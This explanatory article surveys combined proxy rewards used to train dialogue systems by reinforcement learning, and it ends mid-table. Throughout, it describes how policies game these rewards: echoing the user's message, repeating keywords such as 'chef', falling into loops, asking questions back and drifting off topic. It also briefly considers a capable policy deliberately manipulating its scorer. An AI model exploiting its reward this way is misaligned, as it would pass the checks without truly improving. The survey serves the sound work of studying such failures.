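# Combined proxy rewards for dialogue systems: topic coherence, mutual information and fluency, and how optimising them goes wrong

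## Background: training a dialogue system on stand-ins for quality

A dialogue system is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. Some dialogue systems do a specific job, such as booking a table, while others hold open-ended conversations. Engineers have trained some of the open-ended systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system writes a reply, a formula scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more common. The formula is typically a weighted sum of automatic scores for staying on topic, mutual information (roughly, how specific the reply is to the message) and fluency. Each score measures something that tends to go along with conversational quality, not the quality itself, so a system can learn to raise the sum without conversing any better.

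### How a model writes a reply, and why imitation makes it dull

A dialogue model writes a reply one word at a time (more precisely, one token, which may be a piece of a word). At each step, it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, based on the conversation so far and the part of the reply already written. A decoding procedure picks one word and appends it, and this repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words.

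Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. This sum is the reply's log-probability. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more likely reply. For example, three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a reply with probability 0.01 and a natural log-probability of about −4.6, or −1.5 per word. The per-word average is used to compare replies of different lengths.

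The standard training method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the log-probability of the replies people gave in a large collection of human conversations. This imitation produces grammatical sentences, but it also produces dull replies, generic enough to fit almost any message. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and examined its top-ranked replies. For the message "How old are you?", the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79, compared with −1.06 for "I'm fine" and −1.64 for "Twenty-five". The typical per-word probability was therefore about 0.45 for "I don't know" and 0.19 for "Twenty-five".

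Part of the reason is frequency, since "I don't know" occurred in 0.45% of the training sentences, which is a lot for such varied material. A real answer also has to share its probability with every other possible age, while there are few alternatives to the evasive reply. Searching for the most probable reply makes the problem worse, because people do not talk that way. The survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) reports that human text has a lower per-word probability on average than text generated by language models.

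The training objective may not be the only cause of dull replies. In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) reviewed explanations based on the objective, too little randomness in the model, or too weak a signal from the user's message, and added over-confidence. In the outputs they plotted, the probability of the top word kept growing as the reply went on, while the influence of the message faded. The last words were poor, and one reply began to repeat itself. They illustrated this with a single input message and had not tested their proposed remedies, so over-confidence is only a plausible mechanism.

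Repetition also occurs across turns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two copies of a model talk to each other. A conversation that opened with "Where are you going?" had become an endless exchange of "See you later" by the third turn. The researchers blamed maximum-likelihood training, which does not account for repetition. The loop occurred even though the copies were already using one corrective score to choose among candidate replies. That score came from a backward model, which is trained to predict the message from the reply, and was meant to filter out dull answers.

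Loops are hard to leave once they start. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) gave a language model a passage that repeated one sentence about a cemetery and recorded the probability of each next word, which quickly rose to near certainty. Researchers still disagree about what causes loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts an account based on repetition in the training text with one based on copying circuits in the trained network, and notes the lack of a broad comparison across independently trained models. Looping eased as models grew and their training data improved, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that it returned in severe form in models trained to reason at length.

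Word-by-word training can be modified to address these faults. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) adds a term to the usual loss to lower the probability of a chosen set of unwanted words, such as those that have already appeared. This works for faults that a designer can trace to particular words, but whether a reply is relevant, or gives the other person anything to respond to, depends on the whole reply.

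### Rewarding whole replies

Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded human reply with a score. The model in training is now called the policy: a probability distribution over replies, given the conversation so far. The policy samples a reply, and a scoring function returns a number for it, the reward. The training program compares that number with a baseline, roughly the score one would expect for this message, and makes the reply likelier if it beat the baseline and less likely if it fell short. In one line, the policy gradient is

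$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(r - b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(a \mid c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the conversation, $a$ the sampled reply, $r$ its reward, $b$ the baseline and $\theta$ the model's parameters. To raise the expected reward $J$, we take the direction in parameter space that makes each sampled reply more likely, multiply it by the reply's reward minus the baseline, and average over samples.

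Suppose four sampled replies to one message score 2, 3, 3 and 8. Their mean, 4, can serve as a simple baseline. The last reply then gets an upward push of 4, and the others get downward pushes of 2, 1 and 1. Without a baseline, training would push all four up, and the policy would have to learn from the differences between the pushes, which are a much noisier signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the conversation reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update.

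The formula uses only the number $r$, not how the scorer arrived at it, so the score can come from a word count, a similarity measure or another neural network without differentiating through any of them. This also causes problems, because if the fourth reply earned its 8 through a quirk of the scorer, the update is the same as if it had earned the 8 by being witty. The score also weights every word in the reply equally, because the reply's log-probability is a sum over its words.

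A policy can learn only from replies it samples, so engineers start from a model that already writes plausible sentences. Li and colleagues avoided starting from a plain maximum-likelihood model because its dull samples would have given the later training too little variety.

### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

The true objective is what the designer wants, here a conversation that people judge to be good. The training program uses a proxy reward, a score it can compute, in place of this objective. A combined reward is one number made from several proxy rewards, each called a reward term. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues argue in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that reward functions for complex real-world tasks are often best regarded as proxies, because writing down everything that matters is impractical.

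Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings a better conversation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model earns a higher proxy reward on new conversations as well as old ones. Because the fault is in the proxy, a designer who tests on new conversations but keeps the same score won't detect the problem.

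The general observation is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to it was in a paper on British monetary policy that Goodhart gave at the bank's Sydney conference in July 1975. Central banks had targeted the measures of the money supply that had tracked incomes most steadily, and those relationships then broke down. Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people trying to use it for control. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, the line was a throwaway joke based on limited observation. Other writers later came up with the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

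Strongly optimising an imperfect proxy does not always lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues generated thousands of small artificial tasks, such as grid worlds, with randomly drawn true and proxy rewards, and found that the true reward dropped under increasing optimisation in 19.3% of their experiments. None of the tasks involved language, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a dialogue reward will fail.

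A designer's options for dealing with a failing proxy depend on why it fails. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms of failure.

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. If a score equals true quality plus random error, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a topic scorer's errors and the quality it measures follow bell curves of equal width. A reply it scores four points above average will, on average, be only two points better than average, so it is still a good choice but less good than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to beat, because designers can discount high scores by the expected error. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. These views are compatible, because discounting corrects the designer's expectations but leaves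 the noise in the score.

**Extremal Goodhart** arises when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone observed its relationship to quality. Among human replies, those that share more words with the message are usually more relevant, but a reply that copies the message word for word has perfect overlap and no value. People hardly ever reply this way, so a designer who checks the score against human conversations would find nothing wrong. The relationship can also change abruptly, which makes the failure harder to anticipate than a gradual loss to noise.

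**Causal Goodhart** happens when a policy raises the score without changing whatever normally makes the score and quality rise together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality. A policy rewarded for length can pad its replies without making them more informative.

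**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with its own goals. Suppose a designer trains a scorer on users' thumbs-up ratings, and a group of users who want to promote a product approve every reply that names it. The scorer learns to favour those replies, and the policy learns to produce them. The policy itself could be the adversary if it were capable enough to manipulate its scorer deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left that case out because its 2022 models were considered too weak for it, a reason that may not hold for later models.

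How much damage optimisation does depends on the scorer's rarest mistakes. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between score and goal. If a scorer occasionally overrates a reply by a huge margin, those mistakes will fill the very top of its ranking, and training pushes the system towards the replies ranked highest. A scorer can therefore agree well with human judges on ordinary replies and still be a poor training target. The replies that do the damage are exploits, which score high on the reward but are poor by the true objective.

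### Why open-ended conversation is exposed

A program can check whether a booking system booked the right table, but chat has no such outcome to check. It also has no single correct reply to compare against, since many different replies to one message can be good. Researchers have used measures such as BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference reply, but Li and colleagues left it out of their 2016 evaluation, noting that its link to response quality was disputed.

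People could rate the replies instead, but this is too slow and expensive to do at every training step. Lambert describes training runs of thousands or even millions of batches. At 256 replies a batch, ten thousand batches would need more than two and a half million ratings, each from a person who had read the conversation, and training would have to pause until the ratings arrived. The usual solution is to collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to predict them. This brings the scores closer to what people think, but the reward model is still a proxy, and the people who supplied the judgements may not want what later users want.

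Combining scores is appealing because each added term can rule out exploits that the others let through, provided that its errors fall in different places. For example, a dull reply can pass a fluency test but fail a test of mutual information, while an ungrammatical string of on-topic words should do the reverse. Li and colleagues applied this principle when they rewarded a weighted sum of ease of answering, new information and coherence. But the policy is trained only on the total, so a large enough gain on one term can outweigh losses on all the rest. Every new scorer also adds errors that training can exploit. Manheim and Garrabrant remark in a footnote that using several metrics "follows similar dynamics" to using one, but they don't work the case out. Designers need to know whether adding more proxies protects the true objective or creates new ways to miss it.

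## Choosing what to reward: the joint designs that have been tried

In 2016 Li and colleagues trained a chatbot on a weighted sum of three scores they had written by hand. They wanted to avoid replies that are probable, grammatical and relevant but leave the other speaker with nothing to say. Maximum-likelihood training does not account for this problem because it treats each reply in isolation, so their reward scored a reply partly by what was likely to come after it.

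### Three terms for keeping a conversation going

The term for ease of answering penalises replies that invite a dull reply in return. Li and colleagues wrote a list $S$ of eight stock evasions, such as "I have no idea", and used an ordinary supervised model to compute how likely each one was as an answer to the new reply $a$:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a)$$

Here $N_S$ is the number of evasions on the list and $N_s$ is the number of words in evasion $s$. The score is high when none of the evasions is a likely answer to the reply. The eight sentences don't cover every dull answer, but the researchers expected many others to lie close to them in the model's vector space, so a reply that makes the eight unlikely should make the others unlikely too. The probabilities come from the fixed supervised model rather than the policy, because otherwise the policy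 could raise its score by becoming less likely to produce "I have no idea" after any message.

The term for information flow penalises a speaker for saying much the same thing twice running. The model's encoder turns each turn into a vector, and the score depends on the cosine between the speaker's previous turn and the new one:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{\text{previous}}, h_{a})$$

Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, which gives a score of 0. The score grows as the vectors diverge, reaching 0.7 at a cosine of 0.5 and 4.6 at a cosine of 0.01.

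Either of these terms could reward nonsense, since a jumble of words is unlike anything the speaker has just said. Li and colleagues added a term for semantic coherence to avoid replies that are "highly rewarded but are ungrammatical or not coherent":

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a \mid c) + \frac{1}{N_m}\log p_{\text{back}}(m \mid a)$$

The forward half is the average log-probability of the reply given the last two turns, $c$. The backward half is the backward model's average log-probability for the message $m$, which is low when the reply is generic. The researchers describe this sum as the mutual information between the reply and the preceding turns. The full reward was $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$, so $r_3$, the term meant to prevent nonsense, had as much weight as the other two combined.

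Some invented scores show how the terms trade off. Suppose a reply that nearly repeats the speaker's last turn scores 1 for ease of answering, 0.05 for information flow and −3 for coherence, giving a weighted total of −1.24. A relevant question scores 3, 1.2 and −4, in the same order, for a higher total of −0.95. But a remark on an unrelated subject might score 3, 4.6 and −5.5, which gives it the highest total, −0.85, despite the lowest coherence score.

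Li and colleagues trained their model in three stages. They first fitted it to about 80 million pairs of turns from film subtitles, then used reinforcement learning on the coherence score alone to get a starting policy. Finally, they simulated conversations between two speakers and applied the full reward. To start these conversations well, they took 10 million subtitle messages and kept the 800,000 least likely to prompt the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". The conversations ran for two turns at first and later for up to five, with five candidate replies at each turn. Rewards were summed over the whole conversation, so each reply's reward included those for the turns it led to.

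### What the judges preferred

For the automatic tests, the researchers started simulated conversations from 1,000 opening messages. A conversation ended when a speaker gave a dull reply, or when two successive turns by one speaker shared more than 80% of their words. The average length was 2.68 turns for a plain supervised model, 3.40 for a model that used mutual information to choose among candidate replies, and 4.48 for the policy trained on the combined reward. This test favours the combined reward, because two of the reward's terms penalise dullness and repetition, the same faults that end a conversation.

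Human judges provide a more independent test. Three judges compared each pair of outputs from the combined-reward policy and the mutual-information model. The test used 500 items for each question about single replies, and 200 simulated five-turn conversations.

| Question for the judges | Combined reward won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single reply is better? | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which single reply is easier to answer? | 52% | 23% | 25% |
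| Which conversation is better? | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The reward improved conversation, at least between simulated speakers, but individual replies were hardly better than before. The researchers had expected this because they were optimising for long-term reward. A designer who tested only single replies would have concluded that the new training did almost nothing. BLEU would have been even more misleading, since the combined-reward policy scored 1.28, lower than the mutual-information model's 1.44.

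It is less clear which change helped. The winning policy had two extra reward terms but had also been trained on simulated conversations, and Li and colleagues did not report results for each term separately. The judges also read conversations between two machines rather than talking to one themselves.

### How the first design went wrong

The policy tended to end its replies with a question for the user. This was partly what the researchers wanted, and a reply such as "I'm 16, why are you asking?" answers the user's question before asking another. But when asked "What's your full name?", the policy replied "What's yours?", which is easy to answer but gives the user no information.

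A clearer exploit was a loop of three lines. One line asks the other speaker's age, the next answers "Twelve" and asks for a name, and the third answers "Daniel", then the first line returns. Because the two speakers alternate, each says all three lines before repeating one. The information-flow term compares a turn only with the same speaker's previous turn, so it penalises the shortest loops, like the endless "See you later" that Li and colleagues had set out to stop, but not this one. They blamed the limited history that their model considered.

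The policy also sometimes switched to a less relevant topic, like the unrelated remark in the invented example above. The researchers saw this as a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition. Even the sample conversations they chose to illustrate their success ended in "I don't know what you are talking about", though some turns later than before. They wrote that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and that ideally the system would receive its rewards from people.

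### Topic similarity, mutual information and fluency

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, studied reinforcement learning for dialogue systems that adapt to their users. *Multitask Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Dialog Generation* (2021) presents a system with a different set of three rewards. The topic coherence reward measures the similarity between a representation of what the reply is about and a representation of the conversation so far. The mutual information reward measures how strongly the reply is related to the previous utterance in particular. For the third reward, a language model scores the reply for grammar and fluency.

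This separates relevance from grammar, which the 2016 reward covered with a single term. A designer can tell from the separate scores whether a bad reply is off topic, unconnected to the last message or badly written.

The system in *Multitask Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Dialog Generation* also learns a side task, recognising a user's characteristics from the input sentence. Actor-critic was the best of three reinforcement learning methods. It uses a second network that learns to estimate the expected reward, which serves as a baseline for the policy. On two real-life data sets, the system beat competing methods on human evaluation, BLEU and perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, where lower is better). Because these results are for the whole system, including the side task, they are only weak evidence for the three rewards alone.

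The topic term rewards nearly the opposite of what the information-flow term rewards. Li and colleagues rewarded the policy for moving away from what a speaker had just said, while the later design rewards it for staying close to the conversation so far. A policy would naturally exploit the information-flow term by drifting off topic and the topic term by repeating what has already been said. A reply that copies the user's message should score well on all three terms of the later design, because it is on topic, makes the message easy to recover, and is as fluent as whatever the user wrote. This follows from the definitions and is not an observation of the trained system, but it shows that several terms can fail to penalise the same bad reply.

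### Terms that guard other terms

Later designers still added several scores together, but they chose different scores. *Know More about Each Other* (2019) uses PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker has a short written profile, with sentences such as "i have a dog named max". Its reward is a score for how much of the profiles a conversation covers, minus a score for repetition, plus a score for coherence. Liu, Chen and colleagues used the same collection in *You Impress Me* (2020). They reasoned that a good conversation helps people get to know each other, so they rewarded utterances that fit the speaker's profile and would give the listener an accurate impression.

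*Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a program with a narrower task. It inserts or replaces sentences in volunteers' replies to people seeking support on the platform TalkLife, to make the replies more empathic.

| System | Reward term | Weight | Fault to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Ease of answering | 0.25 | Replies that invite a dull answer |
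| | Information flow | 0.25 | A speaker repeating the previous turn |
| | Semantic coherence | 0.5 | High-scoring replies that are ungrammatical or incoherent |
| *Multitask Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Dialog Generation* | Topic similarity to the history | – | Replies off the subject |
| | Mutual information with the previous utterance | – | Replies unconnected to the last message |
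| | Language-model score | – | Ungrammatical or awkward replies |
| *Know More about Each Other* | Coverage of the profiles | 1 | Conversations with little content |
| | Repetition, subtracted | 1 | Restating the same facts |
| | Coherence | 1 | Replies that do not fit the context or the profiles |
| Liu and colleagues | Language style | 0.4 | Wording unlike a person's |
| | Discourse coherence | 0.1 | Well-written replies that ignore the context |
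| | Mutual persona perception | 0.5 | Human-sounding replies that reveal nothing about the speakers |
| Sharma and colleagues | Change in empathy | 1.0 | Replies that show little empathy |
| | Fluency | 10.0 | Empathic but ungrammatical replies |
| | Sentence coherence | 0.1 | Fluent sentences that do not belong together |
| | Mutual information | 0.1 | The same sympathetic reply for everyone |

The weights are a poor guide to how much each term influences the total reward, because the terms have different scales. Fluency has a weight of 10.0, but its score is the inverse of perplexity. At the system's reported perplexity of 7.36, that score is about 0.14, so the weighted term contributes about 1.4 to the total, slightly less than the 1.6 from the average gain in empathy.

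Many of the terms in the table make up for a weakness in another term, and the empathy system has the longest chain of these. Its main reward comes from a classifier that rates empathy from 0 to 6. A policy could score well on such a classifier by expressing the right sentiments in broken English, such as "Scary it is manic being", an example from Sharma and colleagues. A fluency term penalises broken English but allows well-formed sentences that make no sense together, such as congratulations on a promotion in the middle of a reply to someone who has lost a job. The coherence term is meant to penalise these. The program could still add "I understand how you feel" to every reply, because that sentence is empathic, fluent and coherent, so the mutual information term rewards replies that are specific to the person's post.

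Liu and colleagues built up their reward in a similar way. A language model scores the wording of a reply without its context, so they added a classifier that estimates whether the reply is a plausible next turn. These two terms encourage human-like replies but not mutual understanding, so they also added a persona term. *Know More about Each Other* includes a repetition score because a measure of coverage alone does not stop speakers from repeating facts.

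Designers give two reasons for combining rewards. The first is that conversation has several parts and the reward should include them all. Li and colleagues described good conversations as forward-looking, informative and coherent, and gave each property a term. *Know More about Each Other* names exchanging information and enhancing interaction as the two factors in human conversation, and adds up its scores to get one training signal for both. The second reason is to protect other qualities while increasing a main one. Sharma and colleagues wanted their system to increase empathy, and used the remaining terms to protect qualities that it might otherwise sacrifice.

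These arguments imply different weights. If each term measures part of the goal, its weight should reflect how much that part matters. If a term is there to prevent an exploit, it needs only enough weight to remove the exploit's advantage, and any more will distort replies that were already acceptable. A weighted sum treats both kinds of term the same way, so it keeps rewarding extra fluency even after the reply is fluent enough.

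### What the added terms contributed

Sharma and colleagues tested two of their safeguards, the sentence coherence and mutual information terms, by retraining the system without each one. The average gain in empathy fell from 1.641 to 1.613 in both cases. The qualities these terms were meant to protect barely changed. Sentence coherence fell from 0.3030 to 0.3005 without the coherence term. The variety of word pairs rose from 0.381 to 0.386 without the mutual information term, even though that term was partly meant to promote diversity. Graduate students in clinical psychology preferred the full system for empathy in about 55% of comparisons with the reduced versions, a small but statistically significant preference.

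With weights of 0.1, the two guards may have been too weak to have much effect. Or this policy, which started from a model that already wrote plausible replies, may never have had much tendency toward the exploits they were supposed to block. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also did not test a version without the fluency term, which probably had far more influence than the guards.

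The full system also had the lowest sentence-coherence score in the main comparison, 0.303, even though it was rewarded for sentence coherence. Its designers point out that it wrote about 70% more sentences than the others, and that a one-sentence reply automatically gets a perfect score. This defence is reasonable, but it also shows a weakness in the score, because a policy with a strong enough coherence reward could raise it by writing fewer sentences.

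Liu and colleagues added their reward terms one at a time. On the harder version of PersonaChat, which uses reworded profiles, BLEU was 0.56 after supervised training. It rose to 0.60 with the language-style reward, 0.61 when they added discourse coherence, and 0.75 when they added the persona term. Most of the improvement came with the persona term, although the order of addition may have affected each term's share. They also tried directly rewarding word overlap with the recorded replies and found the result "far from satisfactory".

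People then rated 200 replies from each system on a scale from 1 to 4. The new system averaged 2.62, against 2.02 and 1.96 for two strong competitors. But only replies consistent with the speaker's profile could get the top mark, and the most heavily weighted reward term measures something close to that consistency. Neither competitor was the same model without reinforcement learning, so the ratings also don't isolate the effect of the reward.

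After rounds of training, two familiar faults returned: the simulated conversations sometimes fell into repeated cycles, and the bots asked redundant questions. Liu and colleagues suspected that poor reward settings had caused the questions. The persona term itself is another plausible cause, because it credits an utterance for what it leads the other speaker to reveal. Asking about hobbies earns a share of the reward for the answer, and none of the three terms directly penalises asking again.

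*Know More about Each Other* reports the worst result for the 2016 reward, using a newer model that selects facts from a profile before writing a reply. Training with the reward lowered the proportion of distinct word pairs from 0.092 to 0.049, and a measure of word overlap with the profiles from 0.169 to 0.094. In one sample conversation, a speaker claims to be a chef and then repeats the word "chef" a dozen times in a single turn. The information-flow term compares whole turns, so it does not penalise repetition within one. The coherence term might even have favoured the repetition, because a language model assigns a repeated word higher and higher probability. The researchers who ran this test had a competing method, so the result may understate what the reward could achieve with careful tuning.

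They blamed the damage on reinforcement learning in the decoder, the part of the model that chooses the words. Their own system has no fluency reward. Instead, they froze the decoder after supervised training and let the reward change only the choice of profile facts. In 100 pairs of simulated conversations, judges preferred this system 79 times and the rerun of the 2016 method 12 times. Against the newer model without reinforcement learning, it won 65 to 17.

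The combined reward also correlated fairly well with the judges' overall scores, at 0.62 compared with 0.52 for the best individual automatic measure. Keeping the decoder fixed meant that the policy could not earn reward by distorting its sentences, which is a more direct protection than penalising distorted ones. However, it also meant that reinforcement learning could no longer improve the wording.

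## Scoring topic coherence

The topic term must score whether a reply is about the same thing as the conversation. Designers have computed this score using topic models, word vectors or trained classifiers. All three methods usually give a low score to a reply about tax that follows a message about a dog, but they differ in which bad replies they score too highly.

### Topic proportions

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a statistical model of how the words in a text are generated. It represents each topic as a set of word probabilities, so that "leash" and "vet" are likely in one topic and "goal" and "referee" in another. Each text is a mixture of topics. To produce a word, the model draws a topic from the text's mixture and then a word from that topic. Given a large collection of texts, a fitting program looks for the topics and mixtures that make the observed words most probable. Words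 that often occur in the same texts end up in the same topic, and nobody has to label the topics in advance. The fitted model can then estimate the mixture for a new reply, for example 80% pets and 20% health.

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Emotional Editing Constraint Conversation Generation*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2019), who are not the group that designed the 2016 reward, used LDA this way for a chatbot that replies with a chosen emotion. Their topic term is in effect the log of the probability that LDA assigns to the message's topic in the reply. A reply that is 80% on topic scores −0.2, and one that is 10% on topic scores −2.3. The printed formula has a minus sign, as a loss would, so a policy that maximised it as written would be rewarded for leaving the topic. In the reward for the finished reply, the topic and emotion terms each had a weight of 0.25, and a coherence term built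 like the one from 2016 had a weight of 0.5. Four annotators rated how logically the replies matched the messages, from 0 to 2. The system averaged 1.17, against 0.76 for a plain supervised model and 1.12 for the best earlier system. The study included no version without the topic term, so it gives little evidence about LDA as a reward.

LDA ignores word order and estimates a text's topic mixture only from the words it contains. Many chat replies, such as "Sounds good, see you there", contain no words that belong to one topic more than another, so their estimated mixtures mostly reflect the model's starting assumptions.

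### Cosine similarity

A word vector is a list of numbers, learned from a large body of text, that places words used in similar company close together. Averaging the vectors of the words in a sentence gives a rough vector for the sentence. The topic score is then the cosine of the angle between the message's vector $u$ and the reply's vector $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

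This example uses invented vectors with two dimensions, whereas real ones have hundreds. For the message "My dog is ill", we average only the content words, "dog" (4, 0) and "ill" (0, 2), to get (2, 1). If the reply "Call the vet" averages (1, 2), the top of the fraction is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Both vectors have length √5, so the bottom is 5 and the cosine is 0.8. The reply "Should we cancel dinner?" is considerate but changes the subject. If it averages (1, −1), its cosine with the message is 1 ÷ (√5 × √2), or about 0.32.

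A high cosine means little more than that two sentences use words from the same topic. "My dog isn't ill" has the same content words as the message, so it gets the same vector. "Paris" is close to "What is the capital of Italy?" even though it is the wrong answer. The measure is also symmetric, so swapping a question and its answer doesn't change the score. The easiest exploit for a policy in training is to echo the user, since any vector has a cosine of 1 with itself. A string of topic words scores nearly as high.

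See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, showed what happens to replies as the pressure towards similarity grows. They did not use reinforcement learning. Instead, they steered a trained model while it was writing, by adding a bonus to each candidate word's log-probability equal to a weight times the cosine between that word and the user's last message. With a weight of 5, a word with a cosine of 0.4 gets a bonus of 2, which makes it about seven times likelier relative to a word with a cosine of 0. These are replies to the message "Do you go get coffee often":

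| Weight | Cosine with the message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 | I do, when I am not playing the piano. |
| 5 | 0.40 | I do, usually at starbucks. |
| 8 | 0.59 | Not usually, especially when you drink latte. |
| 11 | 0.72 | Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc. |

The first increase in score comes with a better reply. After that, the replies get worse as the score keeps rising, and the last one is mostly a list of drinks.

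The researchers then tested weights of −10, 5, 10 and 13 on people. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns and rated it on eight qualities, including whether it listened and whether it made sense. None of the four weights did better than no control. This surprised See and colleagues, who had read 100 examples beforehand and judged that the model with a weight of 5 was less likely to ignore the user. The crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener, and its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41 on a four-point scale. One explanation the researchers give is that the steered model used rarer words and produced riskier replies, and that the crowdworkers minded a slightly nonsensical reply more than a generic one that was off the subject. Controlling repetition, specificity and the number of questions did make conversations more engaging, so the steering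 method doesn't fail in general. It may have failed here because it scores one word at a time and doesn't measure whether the whole sentence is related to the message.

### How well similarity agrees with people

A designer can check the score against human ratings before any training. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) did this for several automatic measures. Volunteers from a computer science department rated five replies to each of 20 Twitter conversations and 20 conversations from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. The replies ranged from a random utterance to one written by a person. The cosine between averaged word vectors had a correlation of 0.20 with the ratings on Twitter and −0.16 on Ubuntu, and the Ubuntu figure is not distinguishable from zero with this many replies. When the researchers split the raters into two random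 groups, the groups' scores correlated at about 0.95, so the raters agreed on which replies were good.

These cosines compared each reply with a recorded human reply, whereas a topic reward compares it with the conversation. Some of the poor agreement must come from good replies that differed from the recorded one, which would not be a problem for a topic reward. Other errors come from the averaging and would also affect a topic reward. In one example, a person who has "never felt more sad" offers to tell the story, and a system replies that it is "just so happy for you". The vector measures gave this reply a high score. Liu and colleagues attributed the score to the frequent word "i" and to the closeness of "happy" to "welcome", which was in the recorded reply. They concluded that such measures capture how on-topic a reply is, which is far from enough to establish whether it is appropriate.

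Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Coherence for Sequence to Sequence Model in Dialogue Generation*, compared replies with the message itself and were more optimistic. They had three annotators grade 300 generated replies from 1 to 5 and worked out the average cosine for each grade, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

| Human grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
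| Average cosine | 60.2 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 62.1 | 66.4 |

They took this as a sign that similarity is consistent with human judgement and used it to justify coherence rewards. The agreement is real but weak. The averages cover only nine points, and replies with the worst grade, which were ungrammatical or illogical, scored the same as replies graded 3. According to a footnote, the researchers left out replies identical to the message because their similarity would be perfect and their human score probably low. This is sensible for studying ordinary replies, but it means the check doesn't cover copying the message, the exploit that a similarity reward most encourages. That makes this a clear case of extremal Goodhart.

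### Classifiers of coherent and incoherent replies

A classifier can learn relations that cosine similarity cannot express, such as that between a question and its answer. Designers train it on real message-reply pairs as positive examples and on messages paired with replies that don't belong as negative examples. The negatives determine what the classifier learns, because it only has to learn enough to separate the two sets.

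Zhang and colleagues drew their negatives from replies to other messages. These are usually about something else, so a classifier can do well by checking the topic alone. They trained two such scorers. The first turns the message and the reply into one vector each and passes them through a learned matrix, which removes the symmetry of the cosine. The second, MatchPyramid, compares every word of the message with every word of the reply and looks for patterns in the resulting grid. As a further alternative to the plain cosine, they trained the chatbot together with a backward model and used the probability of recovering the message as the reward. They ran the experiment on about 3.8 million pairs from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a similar number from film subtitles. People graded the results from 1 to 5:

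| Training | Weibo | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Cosine reward | 3.08 | 3.02 |
| MatchPyramid reward | 3.11 | 3.08 |
| Learned-matrix reward | 3.21 | 3.11 |
| Reward from a fixed backward model | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Reward from a jointly trained backward model | 3.30 | 3.20 |

Every coherence reward, including the cosine, improved on supervised training. So a crude topic score can help a weak model that often ignores the message, at least over the length of training tested. But the cosine did worse than the fixed backward model, an existing method, and the trained matchers at best roughly equalled the backward model. In one worrying sample, the policy trained with MatchPyramid used the name "Wade" three times in its reply to a post about a dunk by the basketball player Dwyane Wade. The classifier's negative examples were all human-written sentences, so its training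 data probably included no repeated keywords marked as wrong.

*Learning as Conversation* (Cai, Wan and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that teaches a user the contents of a passage. The researchers trained its coherence classifier on Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations based on encyclopedia passages, using the real next reply as the positive example and later replies from the same conversation as negatives. These negatives were harder because they were on the same subject as the real reply, so the classifier had to learn whether a reply fits at that point in the conversation. A second reward, for coverage, measured how much each reply added to the overlap between the bot's words and the passage. The researchers trained bots on each reward alone and on both together. For each type of passage, people held about 32 short conversations with each bot.

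| Passages | Reward | Classifier score | Coherence, rated by people (1–3) | Readability (1–3) | Overall (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
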